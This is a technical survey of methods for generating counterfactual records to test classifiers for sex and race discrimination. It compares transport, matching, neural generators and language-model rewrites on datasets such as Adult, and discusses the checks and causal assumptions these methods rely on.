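The three methods agree closely here, but they had only two fields to adjust, both numeric. The Adult dataset also includes marital status and occupation. On Adult, when the classifier received sex as an input, sequential transport raised women's average score by 0.29, compared with 0.05 for the plain flip.

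Fields without a natural order, such as marital status, have no percentiles, so sequential transport assigns their values at random according to predicted probabilities. To get these probabilities, it trains a model on men to predict marital status from the fields that influence it, then applies the model to the woman's partly altered record. This step doesn't use the woman's own marital status, so a married woman and a divorced woman with the same values in those earlier fields are equally likely to be assigned "married" in their male versions. Running the test again may produce a different answer.

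### Turning marital status into probabilities

In their work on categorical data, Fernandes Machado and colleagues replace the random draw with a matching of probabilities. The method has three steps:

1. A model predicts each person's marital status from their other fields, and the predicted probabilities replace the recorded status.
2. Optimal transport moves the women's probabilities so that they resemble the men's.
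3. The most likely status becomes the counterpart's marital status.

Suppose the model gives a woman a 20% chance of being married, 40% of never having married and 40% of being separated. Probabilities must add up to one, so the method works with the logarithms of their ratios. In the simplest case, the second step multiplies each ratio by a constant. If it multiplies the ratio of married to separated by 12, from 0.5 to 6, and the ratio of never married to separated by 2, from 1 to 2, the new probabilities are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9, or 67%, 22% and 11%. The woman's male counterpart is then married.

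Fernandes Machado and colleagues describe two versions of the second step. One assumes that the logarithms follow normal curves, which gives a simple formula. The other, Dirichlet transport, works directly on the probabilities and matches people using the cost

c(x, y) = ln[(1/d) Σ yᵢ/xᵢ] − (1/d) Σ ln(yᵢ/xᵢ)

where x and y are two people's lists of probabilities and d is the number of categories. This cost depends on ratios, so a change from 1% to 2% can matter as much as one from 20% to 40%. It is zero when the two lists are the same.

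In a test of Dirichlet transport on loan purposes in the German Credit data, one woman who had borrowed for equipment received three male counterparts. Two of them had also borrowed for equipment, and together they had 91% of the weight. The normal-curve version also made equipment her counterpart's most likely purpose, with a probability of 70%. Because the sex field in these data is unreliable, the example is useful only as an illustration.

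The results for Adult come from the normal-curve version:

| | Married | Never married | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 44% | 41% |
| Women's average probabilities after transport | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| Men | 62% | 27% | 12% |

Transport brings the women's averages much closer to the men's, but makes marriage somewhat too likely. Fernandes Machado and colleagues suggest this happens because the logarithms stop following a normal curve when some probabilities are close to zero. A cruder model, which predicted marital status only from occupation, age and hours, gave averages closer to the men's. A good match between the averages therefore does not prove that the individual predictions are accurate.

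The third step can make the mismatch worse. If every woman's probabilities after transport were 67%, 25% and 8%, choosing the most likely status would make them all married. Drawing a status at random, which Fernandes Machado and colleagues also suggest, would keep the proportions but bring back the uncertainty. Like sequential transport, the method also discards the person's recorded status, because the first step predicts it from the other fields. This is a serious weakness if the tester wants to know what would have happened to a particular divorced woman.

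### Percentiles within the same outcome

*The Matrix Reloaded* (Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues, 2024) proposes simpler rules that require much less computing. For numbers and ordered categories, the rules match percentiles among people with the same outcome label. For example, if a healthy woman's testosterone is at the 70th percentile among healthy women, her male counterpart gets the level at the 70th percentile among healthy men.

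For yes-or-no fields, the method first changes any value that is too unlikely in the other group, so a pregnant woman becomes a man who isn't pregnant. It then changes any remaining value whose share differs between the two groups by at least 50 percentage points. The tester can set a different threshold, exclude fields that experts consider unrelated to sex, and discard altered records that lie far from the rest of the data.

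A threshold works well for pregnancy but poorly for marriage. In Adult, the shares of men and women who are married differ by 48 points. The rule would leave everybody's marital status unchanged if the shares were the same within each income class, but it would change everybody's if the share of married men were 65%. The published formula ignores the direction of the difference, so it would turn unmarried women into married men and married women into unmarried men. About 86% of the altered men would be married.

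Keeping the outcome label fixed is also a strong assumption. In Adult, it means a woman who earned less than 50,000 dollars would also have earned less as a man. If her employer underpaid her because of her sex, the assumption is false, and the method will search for her counterpart among the wrong men. The assumption is easier to defend for a medical diagnosis, and Pinto and colleagues tested the method mainly on medical data.

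One of their classifiers predicted complications after heart surgery without receiving the patient's smoking status. It correctly identified 74.6% of the non-smokers who had complications and 71.4% of the smokers who did. But when they changed smokers into non-smokers and let every other field vary, the classifier now predicted complications for 22.8% of the smokers it had correctly predicted would recover well. The counterfactual test revealed a pattern that barely showed in the comparison of groups, though only a doctor could judge whether the other changes made medical sense.

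### The nearest person with similar finances

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, use an even simpler method for credit. The counterpart of a woman who repaid her loan is the man who also repaid and whose finances are most similar to hers. In symbols, for a person with record x, label y and protected attribute a, the method picks the person i who minimizes

‖x_F − xᵢ,F‖, with aᵢ ≠ a and yᵢ = y

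where F is the set of financial fields, such as income, credit score and length of employment, all measured in standard deviations. It leaves proxies such as postal code out of the distance. The tester can also set a maximum distance, so that people without a good match drop out of the test.

The counterpart is always a real person, so the record is guaranteed to be plausible. However, the same man can be the nearest match for many women, while other men are never chosen. The matched men may not resemble men in general, so the link between flipsets and demographic parity no longer holds.

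Popoola and Sheppard use the pairs to check whether a classifier gives the same weight to the same fields for both people, and don't claim that the counterparts are causally valid. Differences in fields that the distance ignores can mislead someone who uses the pairs to compare decisions. If marital status isn't among the financial fields, the nearest man to a married woman may be single, and a changed decision could be due to marital status instead of sex. Lenders also only know whether someone repaid if that person received a loan, so this method can't find a counterpart for someone the bank refused.

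### Whether matching copies past inequality

Pinto and colleagues object that transport methods easily reproduce statistical relationships that are undesirable or don't represent the real population. If men earn more partly because employers have favoured them, a woman's male counterpart will have that advantage too.

Suppose that a bank lends only to people who earn at least 50,000 dollars. A woman who earns 40,000 is at the 60th percentile of women, and the methods give her these counterparts:

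| Method | Counterpart's income | Bank's decision on counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| One-attribute flip | 40,000 | Refused |
| Nearest man with similar finances | 40,000 | Refused |
| Percentile among people with the same outcome | 48,000 | Refused |
| Percentile among all men | 52,000 | Accepted |

Only the last method finds a difference, because it reproduces the inequality in pay. This is an advantage when investigating indirect discrimination. If the woman's income is low because of discrimination, comparing her with a man on the same income hides the effect.

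Black and colleagues make a similar point with artificial data whose only field is the number of previous arrests, which is higher in one group than the other. FairTest, an earlier program that searches for discrimination in subgroups, compared people with similar numbers of arrests and found a weaker link between group and decision in every subgroup than in the whole population. FlipTest matched people with different numbers of arrests, and 2,572 of the 10,000 people in the group with more arrests were rated high risk while their matches were rated low risk. None were rated low risk while their matches were rated high risk. Black and colleagues conclude that the right comparison depends on whether the field can justify a difference in treatment.

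With only one field, however, matching adds little to a comparison of groups. The formulas behind these data imply that the classifier labels as high risk about 66% of one group and 38% of the other. This 28-point difference is close to the 25.7% of people whose label changed.

The objection is stronger when the pattern comes from how people came to be in the dataset, like the shortage of wives in Adult. A faithful matching will match most women to married men, and if the classifier favours married people, the test will attribute the difference to sex. The result describes how the classifier treats people in Adult, but would be a poor guide to how a bank treats its applicants. The tester can avoid this particular error by matching people from the bank's own records.

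Matching people by percentile copies existing inequality into the comparison, which can also hide direct discrimination. Imagine a lender that requires an income of 40,000 dollars from women and 52,000 from men. If each threshold falls at the same percentile of its group's incomes, every woman gets the same decision as her male counterpart, so the percentile test detects no discrimination. Yet the lender refuses a man who earns 45,000 and accepts a woman with the same income. A test that changes only the applicant's sex would detect this.

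The same objection applies to the simpler methods. Pinto and colleagues take their percentiles from the same unequal data, and the outcome label may itself reflect past discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard leave income as it is, which treats a woman's lower pay as a fair measure of her finances. A tester can deal with this by running the matching twice, first allowing income to change and then holding it fixed. If the decision changes only in the first run, the dispute is about whether the bank may rely on income.

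## Generating counterfactual records with neural networks

Matching methods pick a person's counterpart from the real people in the data or, as FlipTest does, train a generator to produce similar ones. Testers also use other neural networks, either to generate a plausible record to start a test from or to generate a plausible counterpart for a record they already have. These two tasks are easy to confuse because researchers describe the results of both as "natural".

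### Plausible starting records

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) present LIMI, a program for the first task, in *Latent Imitator*. They object that earlier search programs produce records that break real-world constraints, such as a loan to a ten-year-old.

LIMI uses a generative adversarial network. As in FlipTest, a generator is trained against a second network, the discriminator, to produce realistic records. LIMI's generator starts from a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, instead of a real person's record. Similar latent vectors usually give similar records, so LIMI can search among the vectors instead of editing a record's fields directly.

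Discriminatory pairs are easiest to find near the classifier's decision boundary, where a small change can reverse the decision. A tester who can't see inside the classifier doesn't know where that boundary is, so LIMI approximates it in three steps:

1. It draws a million random latent vectors, turns each into a record and runs the classifier on it.
2. It keeps the vectors for which the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7, and samples 50,000 for each of the two decisions.
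3. It fits a flat boundary, w · z + b = 0, between the accepted and the refused vectors.

Here z is a latent vector, w is a direction of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, and b fixes the boundary's position. LIMI can then move any vector onto the boundary in a single step:

z₀ = z − (w · z + b)w

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8), b is −1 and z is (3, 4), then w · z + b is 4 and z₀ is (0.6, 0.8). Because the real boundary is rarely flat, LIMI also tries the points 0.3 units to either side, (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56). It turns each point into a record, flips the protected attribute, and stops at the first record whose decision changes.

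For sex in the Adult dataset, with a neural network as the classifier, LIMI found 86,065 discriminatory pairs within an hour when it tried the two extra points as well as the point on the boundary, compared with 38,974 when it tried only the boundary point.

Across four datasets and three types of classifier, LIMI found on average 9.42 times as many pairs as six earlier programs and found them 8.71 times as fast. The gain over the strongest of these, ExpGA, was smaller. In the Adult test above, ExpGA found 40,877 pairs at almost the same speed as LIMI, but its records scored 41% for naturalness, compared with 81% for LIMI's. Xiao and colleagues calculate this score by comparing the generated records with the real data, first field by field and then for each pair of fields. On average, LIMI's records were 19.65% more natural than those of the other programs.

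The naturalness score covers only one record from each pair, the one LIMI generated. LIMI makes the other by flipping the protected attribute and leaving every other field unchanged, so a realistic record of a male "Husband" is still paired with a record of a female "Husband".

Xiao and colleagues defend the flip because protected attributes are only weakly correlated with other fields, with an average correlation of 0.09 in Adult. But the average can be low even when one correlation is high. If sex had a correlation of 0.60 with one field and 0.05 with eleven others, the average would still be about 0.10. They also used rank correlation, which means little for a field such as relationship, whose values have no natural order. The mutual information between sex and relationship, 0.27 nats, shows a much closer link.

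After the classifiers were retrained with some of the generated records, the share of Adult records for which changing age changed the decision fell from 26.9% to 17.3%, and the gap between age groups fell from 21 to 17 percentage points. The first result comes from the plain flip, so part of the improvement may be on records that no applicant would submit.

Photographs have no sex field to flip, so Xiao and colleagues had to do something closer to the second task. They fitted another flat boundary between the latent vectors of men and women, reflected each vector across it, and used the generator to produce a whole new face. A smile detector gave different predictions for the two faces in about 5,000 of 50,000 such pairs. The same reflection could in principle produce an adjusted counterfactual for a table, but they did not try this, and it might also change fields unrelated to sex.

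### Autoencoders

A network for the second task has to change whatever depends on sex and keep the rest of the person recognizable. A conditional variational autoencoder does this with an encoder and a decoder:

1. The encoder compresses a record, together with the person's sex, into a short list of numbers called a code. It produces a small range of possible codes and picks one at random.
2. The decoder receives the code and the sex, and rebuilds the record.
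3. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt record, and keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve.
4. To create a counterpart, the tester encodes a woman's record as female and decodes it as male.

Ideally, the code would contain what is individual about the woman, and the decoder would add what depends on sex. But training only rewards the network for rebuilding records with the correct sex, and different codes can allow this equally well. In the earlier example, women work 36 hours a week on average and men 42, and a woman works 40.

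| What the code contains | Her code | Hours when decoded as female | Hours when decoded as male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hours above the average for the person's sex | 4 | 40 | 46 |

Both codes rebuild every real record perfectly, but one gives the same counterpart as a plain flip, while the other matches the causal equation. The extra bell-curve rule makes some codes more likely than others, but it doesn't guarantee the second code.

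The result is harder to predict for categorical fields. If a married woman's code still records that she is a wife, decoding it as male gives the decoder a combination that did not occur in training. Dahal and Kacker argue that such leftover information makes autoencoders change more fields than necessary.

### Partial noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from records. To generate a male counterpart for a particular woman, Dahal and Kacker add some noise to her record, then use the model to remove it and condition the model to produce a male record. Starting from pure noise, as diffusion models usually do, would produce an entirely new record that could not serve as her counterpart.

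For a number, the noisy value is

x_t = √α x + √(1 − α) ε

where x is the original value on a standardized scale, ε is random noise and α falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases. With α at 0.81, the noisy value contains 0.9 times the original and 0.44 times the noise. With α at 0.04, it contains only 0.2 times the original and 0.98 times the noise. For a category such as occupation, adding noise means replacing the value at random with a certain probability.

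The amount of noise determines how much of the woman's original record is kept. Too little may leave "Wife" in a record that now says "Male", and too much produces a random man's record. Dahal and Kacker tried several amounts on separate records and chose the one that best combined a successful change of attribute with a small change to the record.

### Hiding sex from a discriminator

TabChange, Dahal and Kacker's own method, simply flips the protected attribute when its mutual information with every other field is within their threshold of 0.1. Otherwise it trains an encoder and a decoder together with a discriminator, which here tries to predict the person's sex from the code. The discriminator learns to reduce its prediction error, L_dis, while the encoder learns to increase it. The encoder's aim is roughly to minimize

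L = L_rec − λL_dis

where L_rec is the error in the rebuilt record and λ sets the importance of hiding sex. L_rec adds up the squared errors for numbers and a penalty for giving low probability to the correct categories. Training begins mainly with rebuilding and then raises λ up to a limit. Since two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, a discriminator could do fairly well by always answering "male", so the method gives errors on the rarer sex more weight.

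If the code no longer reveals sex, the decoder has to rely on the value that the tester supplies. In the working hours example, the code therefore can't contain the hours themselves, because long hours suggest a man, but it can contain how far the hours are above the average for the person's sex, at least if hours vary equally in both groups.

However, a code that hides sex and rebuilds every record exactly can still produce the wrong counterpart. Suppose women work 36 hours on average and men 42, and the code is a woman's hours minus 36, but 42 minus a man's hours. If hours are spread symmetrically around each average, this code hides sex as well as one that subtracts the average for both sexes, and it still rebuilds every record. But it turns a woman who works 40 hours, more than the average woman, into a man who works 38, less than the average man. A network may be unlikely to learn this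 particular rule, but when records also include occupation and marital status, it is much less obvious which men and women should share a code. Dahal and Kacker also don't report how accurately the discriminator could still predict sex after training, so it is unclear how well the code hides it.

### Results on Adult

Dahal and Kacker compared the three methods on 6,032 records from the Adult dataset, changing the recorded sex in each. They kept a counterpart if it satisfied the rules they had mined from the data.

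| | TabChange | Autoencoder | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparts kept | 99.8% | 100% | 82.8% |
| Average distance from the original | 2.75 | 3.47 | 3.87 |
| Valid counterfactual rate | 63.9% | 32.8% | 4.8% |
| Time to train and run | 46 minutes | 18 minutes | Under 1 minute |

TabChange kept almost as many counterparts as the autoencoder and changed them less. Each category has a column for every possible value, containing 1 for the person's value and 0 for the others. Changing one category therefore alters two columns by 1 each, which moves the record a distance of √2, or 1.41. Changing both sex and relationship moves it a distance of 2.00.

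A distance of 2.75 therefore equals changing about four categories, 3.47 about six, and 3.87 seven or eight. Changes in numeric values also add to the distance, so fewer categories may have changed. Even so, TabChange typically changes more than "Husband" to "Wife". If it also changes a person's education, a different decision by the classifier may have little to do with sex.

The table's valid counterfactual rate counts a counterpart only if it satisfies the mined rules and no other method produced a closer one that also does. TabChange's rate is 63.9%, but only 0.2% of its counterparts broke the rules. The rest of those that didn't count were excluded because another method produced a closer counterpart that also satisfied the rules. The rate therefore depends on which methods are compared. Adding a method that always produced a slightly closer valid counterpart could reduce TabChange's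 rate almost to zero without any change in TabChange's records.

A plain flip would be the closest of all, at 1.41, but Dahal and Kacker did not include it as a competitor for sex in Adult. TabChange had the highest valid rate in eight of the 11 tests that changed a single attribute, but in five of those eight it simply flipped the attribute. It used its neural network in the other six tests and had the highest valid rate in three of them.

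The diffusion model did better when Dahal and Kacker changed race and sex together. They used little noise, and its average distance fell to 2.62, compared with 3.13 for TabChange. Its valid rate was also higher, at 45.8% against 30.0%, although only 62% of its counterparts satisfied the rules, compared with 99.9% of TabChange's. A tester who cares more about plausibility than closeness would choose TabChange despite its lower valid rate.

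### Where TabChange fails

In the ACS Public Coverage data, TabChange had a valid rate of 1.5% for sex, while the autoencoder had 97.4%. TabChange's counterparts satisfied the mined plausibility rules 99.1% of the time, but their average distance from the original records was 4.52, almost twice the autoencoder's 2.34. The pattern was similar for age in the Bank Marketing data, where the diffusion model's counterparts were much closer to the originals than TabChange's.

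These results suggest that hiding the protected attribute does not reliably avoid unnecessary changes. One possible reason is that the encoder can't remove information about sex without also removing information about related fields, which the decoder then has to estimate.

The low pass rates described earlier, 43% for age and 45% for sex, also apply to TabChange on German Credit, where it flips the attribute directly. The autoencoder reached 79% and 85%, but its counterfactuals were very far from the original records. The published results for sex are doubtful because they may describe changing both sex and age. For all three methods, they are identical to the results for changing both, and TabChange's average distance of 2.00 is what two flips would give.

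A tester would also need to know how many of the original records pass the same rules, which Dahal and Kacker don't report. Rules about what commonly occurs have exceptions, and if there were 60 unrelated rules that each held for 99% of people, only about 55% of real people would satisfy all of them. A pass rate of 45% after a flip would then be only slightly below the rate for real people. But if nearly all the original records passed, a 45% pass rate would mean that the flip had made more than half of them implausible.

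TabChange also handles only categorical protected attributes, so it tests for age discrimination using age groups. It can move a person from the younger group to the older one, but it can't change their age from 30 to 60 and extend their work history to match. Dahal and Kacker leave continuous attributes for future work.

Finally, their experiments score the generated records but don't use them to audit a classifier. In an audit, the network's errors in rebuilding a record could be enough to change the classifier's decision. A tester can estimate how often this happens by decoding each woman's record as female as well as male. If the decision changes for 12% of women when their records are decoded as male, but also for 7% when they are decoded as female, more than half of the apparent discrimination could come from the network's errors.

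### Asking a language model for the counterpart

A language model needs no training on the tester's data. The tester can describe a person and ask the model what the record would contain if the protected attribute were different. Researchers first tried this on text. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) tested a program that detects abusive language by asking a Google model to rewrite internet comments without their references to a religion or other identity.

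Human reviewers accepted 62.3% of the model's rewrites of comments about Islam, compared with 84.5% of those made by a simple program that replaced words from a list. The model's most common failure was to leave in some reference to the religion. To reduce the risk of stereotypes, Fryer and colleagues asked the model only to remove identities, not to add them. They recommend that people review at least some of the output.

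Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) applied the idea to tables in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. They gave a person's record to Llama 3, a fairly small language model that ran on their own computer, and asked how the record would look if the person's race were different. They told the model to avoid stereotypes and change only fields that race could plausibly affect. The model could revise each record up to five times.

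Anderson and colleagues then compared the results with a causal graph that an algorithm had estimated from the data. In records of children with suspected urinary infections, 127 of 398 counterparts (32%) contradicted the graph, as did 23% in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. These tables have only seven and six fields, so a model might do worse on Adult. However, the algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden causes, so some of the contradictions may come from errors in the graph.

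The instructions also leave the hardest decision to the model, which is how to change the other features in the record. If it lowers the number of prior offences when it changes a defendant's race from Black to white, the change may correct for unequal policing or reproduce a stereotype about crime, and the altered record looks the same in both cases.

Anderson and colleagues also compared the language model's records with plain flips. They used each set of pairs to calculate a correction that reduces the influence of race inside a classifier. The corrections based on flips had a larger effect but lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points, while those based on the language model's records lowered it by at most 2. They suggest that flips produce unrealistic records, so part of the resulting correction has nothing to do with race. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it,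 because the two sets differed in size and the team had discarded every generated record that contradicted the graph.

A tester might try to improve the records by including examples from the real data in the request. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, found that language models reproduce even mildly skewed patterns in such examples when they generate new rows for Adult and other datasets. Their models created new people rather than counterparts of existing ones, but the risk is probably similar for counterparts. Twenty examples from Adult would contain very few wives, so a model could easily make most of the women it generates unmarried.

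### Stereotypes in generated résumés

A language model can invent more in a résumé than in a table, and testers disagree about how much it should invent. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) prompts a model to write as a professional of a given race and gender and to add awards, leadership roles and clubs that reflect this identity. The result may be more believable than a résumé with only the name changed, but an award is also evidence of merit. If the woman's version lists a better award than the man's, an employer could prefer her for that reason.

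In the résumé study by Guilbeault and colleagues, ChatGPT gave women 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience than men in the same occupations, and graduation dates 1.3 years later, without being instructed to. Compared with the résumés it wrote for applicants with no name or gender specified, the women were younger and less experienced, and the men were older and more experienced. A tester who generates both versions of a résumé from names therefore can't treat either as neutral. If an employer requires five years of experience, some of the women could miss the requirement only because the model gave them less experience.

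The differences can also be too subtle for a reader to notice. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (*Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, 2026) gave several language models 30 real job-seekers' profiles, each under 40 different names, and asked for German résumés. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple classifier still correctly identified whether the original name was male or female for 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7% of Google Gemini's, compared with 50% by guessing.

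Much of the difference came from the word "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral German term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, ChatGPT preferred the gendered "Fachmann" and Gemini preferred "Profi". These choices in effect created a new proxy feature. A screening program that learned to prefer "Profi" would favour men, even though the profiles behind the résumés were identical. Leininger and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that any employer's software would discriminate. They also found no consistent tendency to describe men as assertive and women as caring.

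Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) did find stereotyped wording in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, where they asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates. The job titles and industries did not differ significantly between the sexes, but the model tended to describe women as empathetic and men as strategic and analytical. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different models, languages and tasks, and 24 profiles is a small sample. A tester should check the wording a particular model produces instead of assuming it follows a familiar stereotype.

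Yashwant and colleagues, whose model adds signs of identity to a neutral résumé, propose a check on whether it kept the qualifications the same. With s as the score that the ranking system gives a résumé for a job, the check calculates

Δ = |s(altered résumé) − s(neutral résumé)|

and treats a large value as a sign that the qualifications have changed. But the audit uses a change in the same score as evidence of bias. If the ranking system penalizes women, Δ will be large even when the qualifications are identical, so the check can't distinguish a faulty résumé from a biased system.

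Each of the nine altered versions in their illustration also combines several kinds of signal, although they describe adding one at a time. The first, for example, is an older woman who lives far away and speaks English as well as French. No version changes only sex or only age, so a lower score wouldn't show which attribute was responsible.

They also warn against using the same model to write and score the résumés, because it may score its own style higher. They recommend using models from different companies or families. This is sensible but doesn't show whether the qualifications changed. The tester can check that more directly by listing the dates, degrees, job titles and years of experience in both versions and comparing them before running the classifier. If the woman's version has a year less experience, the tester can correct it or discard the pair.

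## Checking a generated record and whether methods agree

A tester can compare two résumés line by line, but a test on the Adult dataset may involve thousands of generated records. Automatic checks can find many of the implausible ones, but they can't establish whether a plausible male record is the right counterpart for a particular woman's, because that depends on an assumption that data can't confirm.

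### Checks on one record at a time

Dahal, Kacker and colleagues find their plausibility rules with FP-Growth, an algorithm that lists combinations of values that often occur together. For example, a rule might say that a "Husband" is male. The rules work well against blatant contradictions. In the artificial dataset mentioned earlier, whose fields are very strongly related, nearly every plain flip broke a rule.

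The algorithm lists a combination only if it occurs in a large enough share of records. In the company described earlier, ten of the 1,000 employees are on maternity leave. If the tester asks for combinations that occur in at least 5% of records, no rule will include maternity leave, and a generated record of a man on maternity leave will pass the check. Lowering the minimum to 1% would catch that record, but it would also turn coincidences into rules. If ten employees cycle to work and all happen to be over 40, the check would reject a younger cyclist.

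Testers can also measure the distance from a generated record to the nearest real one, which Xiao and colleagues average over their generated records. This distance is a poor way to detect a bad flip, because changing one category moves a record by 1.41, so a plain flip of sex is always within 1.41 of the real record it came from. A female "Husband" therefore gets a small distance, while a real woman of 85 who works 70 hours a week may be much further from anyone else in the data. To learn what distance is normal, the tester can set aside some real records and measure how far each is from its nearest neighbour among the rest.

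### Checks on a whole batch

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison takes one numeric field at a time and finds the largest gap between the cumulative shares of the real and the generated records:

D = max |F_real(x) − F_gen(x)|

Here F_real(x) is the share of real records with a value of x or less, and F_gen(x) is the same share of generated records. If 55% of real men but 70% of generated men work 40 hours or fewer, and the gap is smaller at every other number of hours, D is 0.15. For categories, Xiao and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's real and generated shares.

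The tester should compare generated men with real men, not with the whole dataset. A large difference between the two groups may still be deliberate. For example, someone testing for direct discrimination may keep occupation fixed when changing women's records to men's, so the generated men have the women's mix of occupations.

A batch can pass every single-field comparison and still be full of contradictions:

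| | Real records | Generated records |
|---|---|---|
| Male "Husband" | 50 | 25 |
| Male "Wife" | 0 | 25 |
| Female "Husband" | 0 | 25 |
| Female "Wife" | 50 | 25 |

The real and generated batches each contain 50 men, 50 women, 50 husbands and 50 wives, so comparing them one field at a time shows no difference. But half of the generated records are contradictory, listing a man as a wife or a woman as a husband. Comparing pairs of fields reveals the problem, because sex and relationship are perfectly correlated in the real records and unrelated in the generated ones.

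An average over many pairs can hide the mismatch again. The naturalness score that Xiao and colleagues use gives half its weight to the average over single fields and half to the average over pairs. This pair would score 0.5 out of 1, but the 13 fields they used for Adult form 78 pairs. If the other 77 pairs and all the single fields matched perfectly, the overall score would be 99.7%. The tester should therefore look at the worst pair as well as the average.

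Checking every pair of fields can also miss impossible records. In the survey of couples described earlier, a person's sex and their partner's sex together determine whether the couple is same-sex or opposite-sex. If a generator produced all eight combinations of these three fields equally often, every pair of fields would look exactly as it does in the real data, but half of the records would be impossible.

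A tester can search for such patterns without listing them in advance by training a classifier to tell real records from generated ones. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing. The result depends on the type of classifier. Xiao and colleagues used two types, including logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each field. In its basic form, it would miss the problem with the husbands and wives above, because each field on its own looks the same in both batches. A decision tree that splits on sex and then on relationship would classify 75% of the records correctly.

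The classifier can also raise a false alarm. The Adult dataset stores working hours as whole numbers, so a value of 41.3 hours reveals that a record was generated, even though the person it describes is plausible. The tester should check which fields the classifier relied on before rejecting the batch.

### Why a plausible counterpart can still be wrong

A tester could generate male counterparts for 500 women and then shuffle them so that each woman gets a man generated for someone else. Every check above would give the same result, because none of them uses the pairing. The shuffled counterparts are also just as realistic, so De Lara and colleagues' argument that transport produces realistic counterparts by construction does not show that each woman is paired with the right one.

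A small example illustrates the problem. Let A be a person's sex, and let X be 1 if the person works evenings and 0 otherwise. Let U be a fair coin toss that stands for everything the data don't record. The first model sets X = U for everyone, while the second sets X = U for men and X = 1 − U for women.

| Coin | First model: as a woman | First model: as a man | Second model: as a woman | Second model: as a man |
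|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both models, half of the women and half of the men work evenings, so the tester can't tell the models apart by collecting more records. Even an impossible experiment that assigned people's sex at random would give the same result under both. But changing a person's sex never changes whether they work evenings in the first model and always does in the second. A classifier that accepts only people who work evenings therefore has a discrimination rate of 0% under the first model and 100% under the second.

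Something like the second model could happen in practice. Mothers of young children might take evening shifts while their partners are at home, and fathers of young children might avoid them. If childless men and women followed the opposite pattern and the data didn't record who had children, the result would be the second model.

The problem affects numeric fields as well as yes-or-no ones. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) gives an example in which the field follows a bell curve around zero and one of the two models reverses its sign for half the population. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, uses an imaginary drug trial. Average health is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6, and patients vary around the average equally at both doses. Alice took a dose of 4, and her health was 5. Two models fit the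 trial perfectly but disagree about how she would have done at a dose of 6. Her health would have been 6.9 if patients keep their rank, and 12.6 if the ranks reverse.

### The assumption that picks one answer

To get a single answer, the tester has to assume something about how a person's value in one group relates to their value in the other. The usual assumption, which fairadapt also uses, is that people keep their rank. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) proves that this assumption leaves only one possible value for the counterpart.

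Some methods implicitly assume that ranks are preserved. In the earlier equation for weekly hours, 42 − 6 × female + U, changing female to male adds six hours to every woman's total, so the women's order stays the same. De Lara points out that all models with an added background term preserve ranks in this way. Alvarez and Ruggieri use such models for counterfactual situation testing because these models simplify the calculation, although the method would also work with other kinds.

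*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) notes that ranks are well defined only for continuous fields. For a field such as evening work, a tester can use a related assumption called comonotonicity, which means that if one woman has a higher value than another, her counterpart's value is at least as high as the other counterpart's. In the coin example, this assumption selects the first model.

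Assuming comonotonicity affects how many people have a counterpart who differs from them. Suppose that 30% of women and 50% of men work evenings. At least 20% of women, the gap between the two shares, must then have a counterpart who differs from them in whether they work evenings. The figure could be as high as 80%, if all the women who work evenings had counterparts who don't. Comonotonicity gives 20%, the lowest figure that fits the data. In a lawsuit over the classifier, the company would therefore have reason to favor this assumption and the applicant would have reason to question it.

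*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) uses a different rule, keeping the counterfactual as close as possible to the actual record, and reports that the results agree better with intuition. That agreement doesn't confirm the rule, though intuition may be a reasonable guide when nothing else is available.

More data wouldn't confirm any of these assumptions. As *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) explains, data can at best reveal the distribution of outcomes under each condition separately, not how one person's outcomes under the two conditions are related. To check whether a woman would have kept her rank, the tester would have to observe her life as a man too. The tester can instead report the whole range, here from 20% to 80%. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025)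 applies this idea to counterfactual fairness, with race and a score for the risk of reoffending as its example. A range this wide may not satisfy a court, but it shows how much a single figure depends on the assumption.

### The same women under four methods

Even methods that all rely on ranks can disagree. *Adult Dataset*, a chapter in the companion book to Fernandes Machado and colleagues' work on sequential transport, uses four methods to generate male counterfactuals for the same 662 women. Two logistic regressions, one with sex as an input and one without, then predict whether each person earns more than $50,000. The sample of 2,000 people omits the relationship field, so changing sex can't produce a man listed as "Wife".

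The table shows the average change in score and the share of records that score above 0.50. The shares follow from the chapter's error rates.

| Records | Average change, classifier receives sex | Average change, unaware classifier | Accepted, classifier receives sex | Accepted, unaware classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women as recorded | – | – | 3% | 5% |
| One-attribute flip | 0.05 | 0.00 | 5% | 5% |
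| Optimal transport | 0.17 | 0.12 | 19% | 18% |
| Fairadapt | 0.24 | 0.20 | 27% | 25% |
| Sequential transport | 0.29 | 0.25 | 34% | 33% |
| Real men | – | – | 23% | 23% |

The three methods that adjust other fields all give a much larger difference than the flip does, including for the unaware classifier, but its size varies by method. For the unaware classifier, the average change is more than twice as large with sequential transport as with optimal transport.

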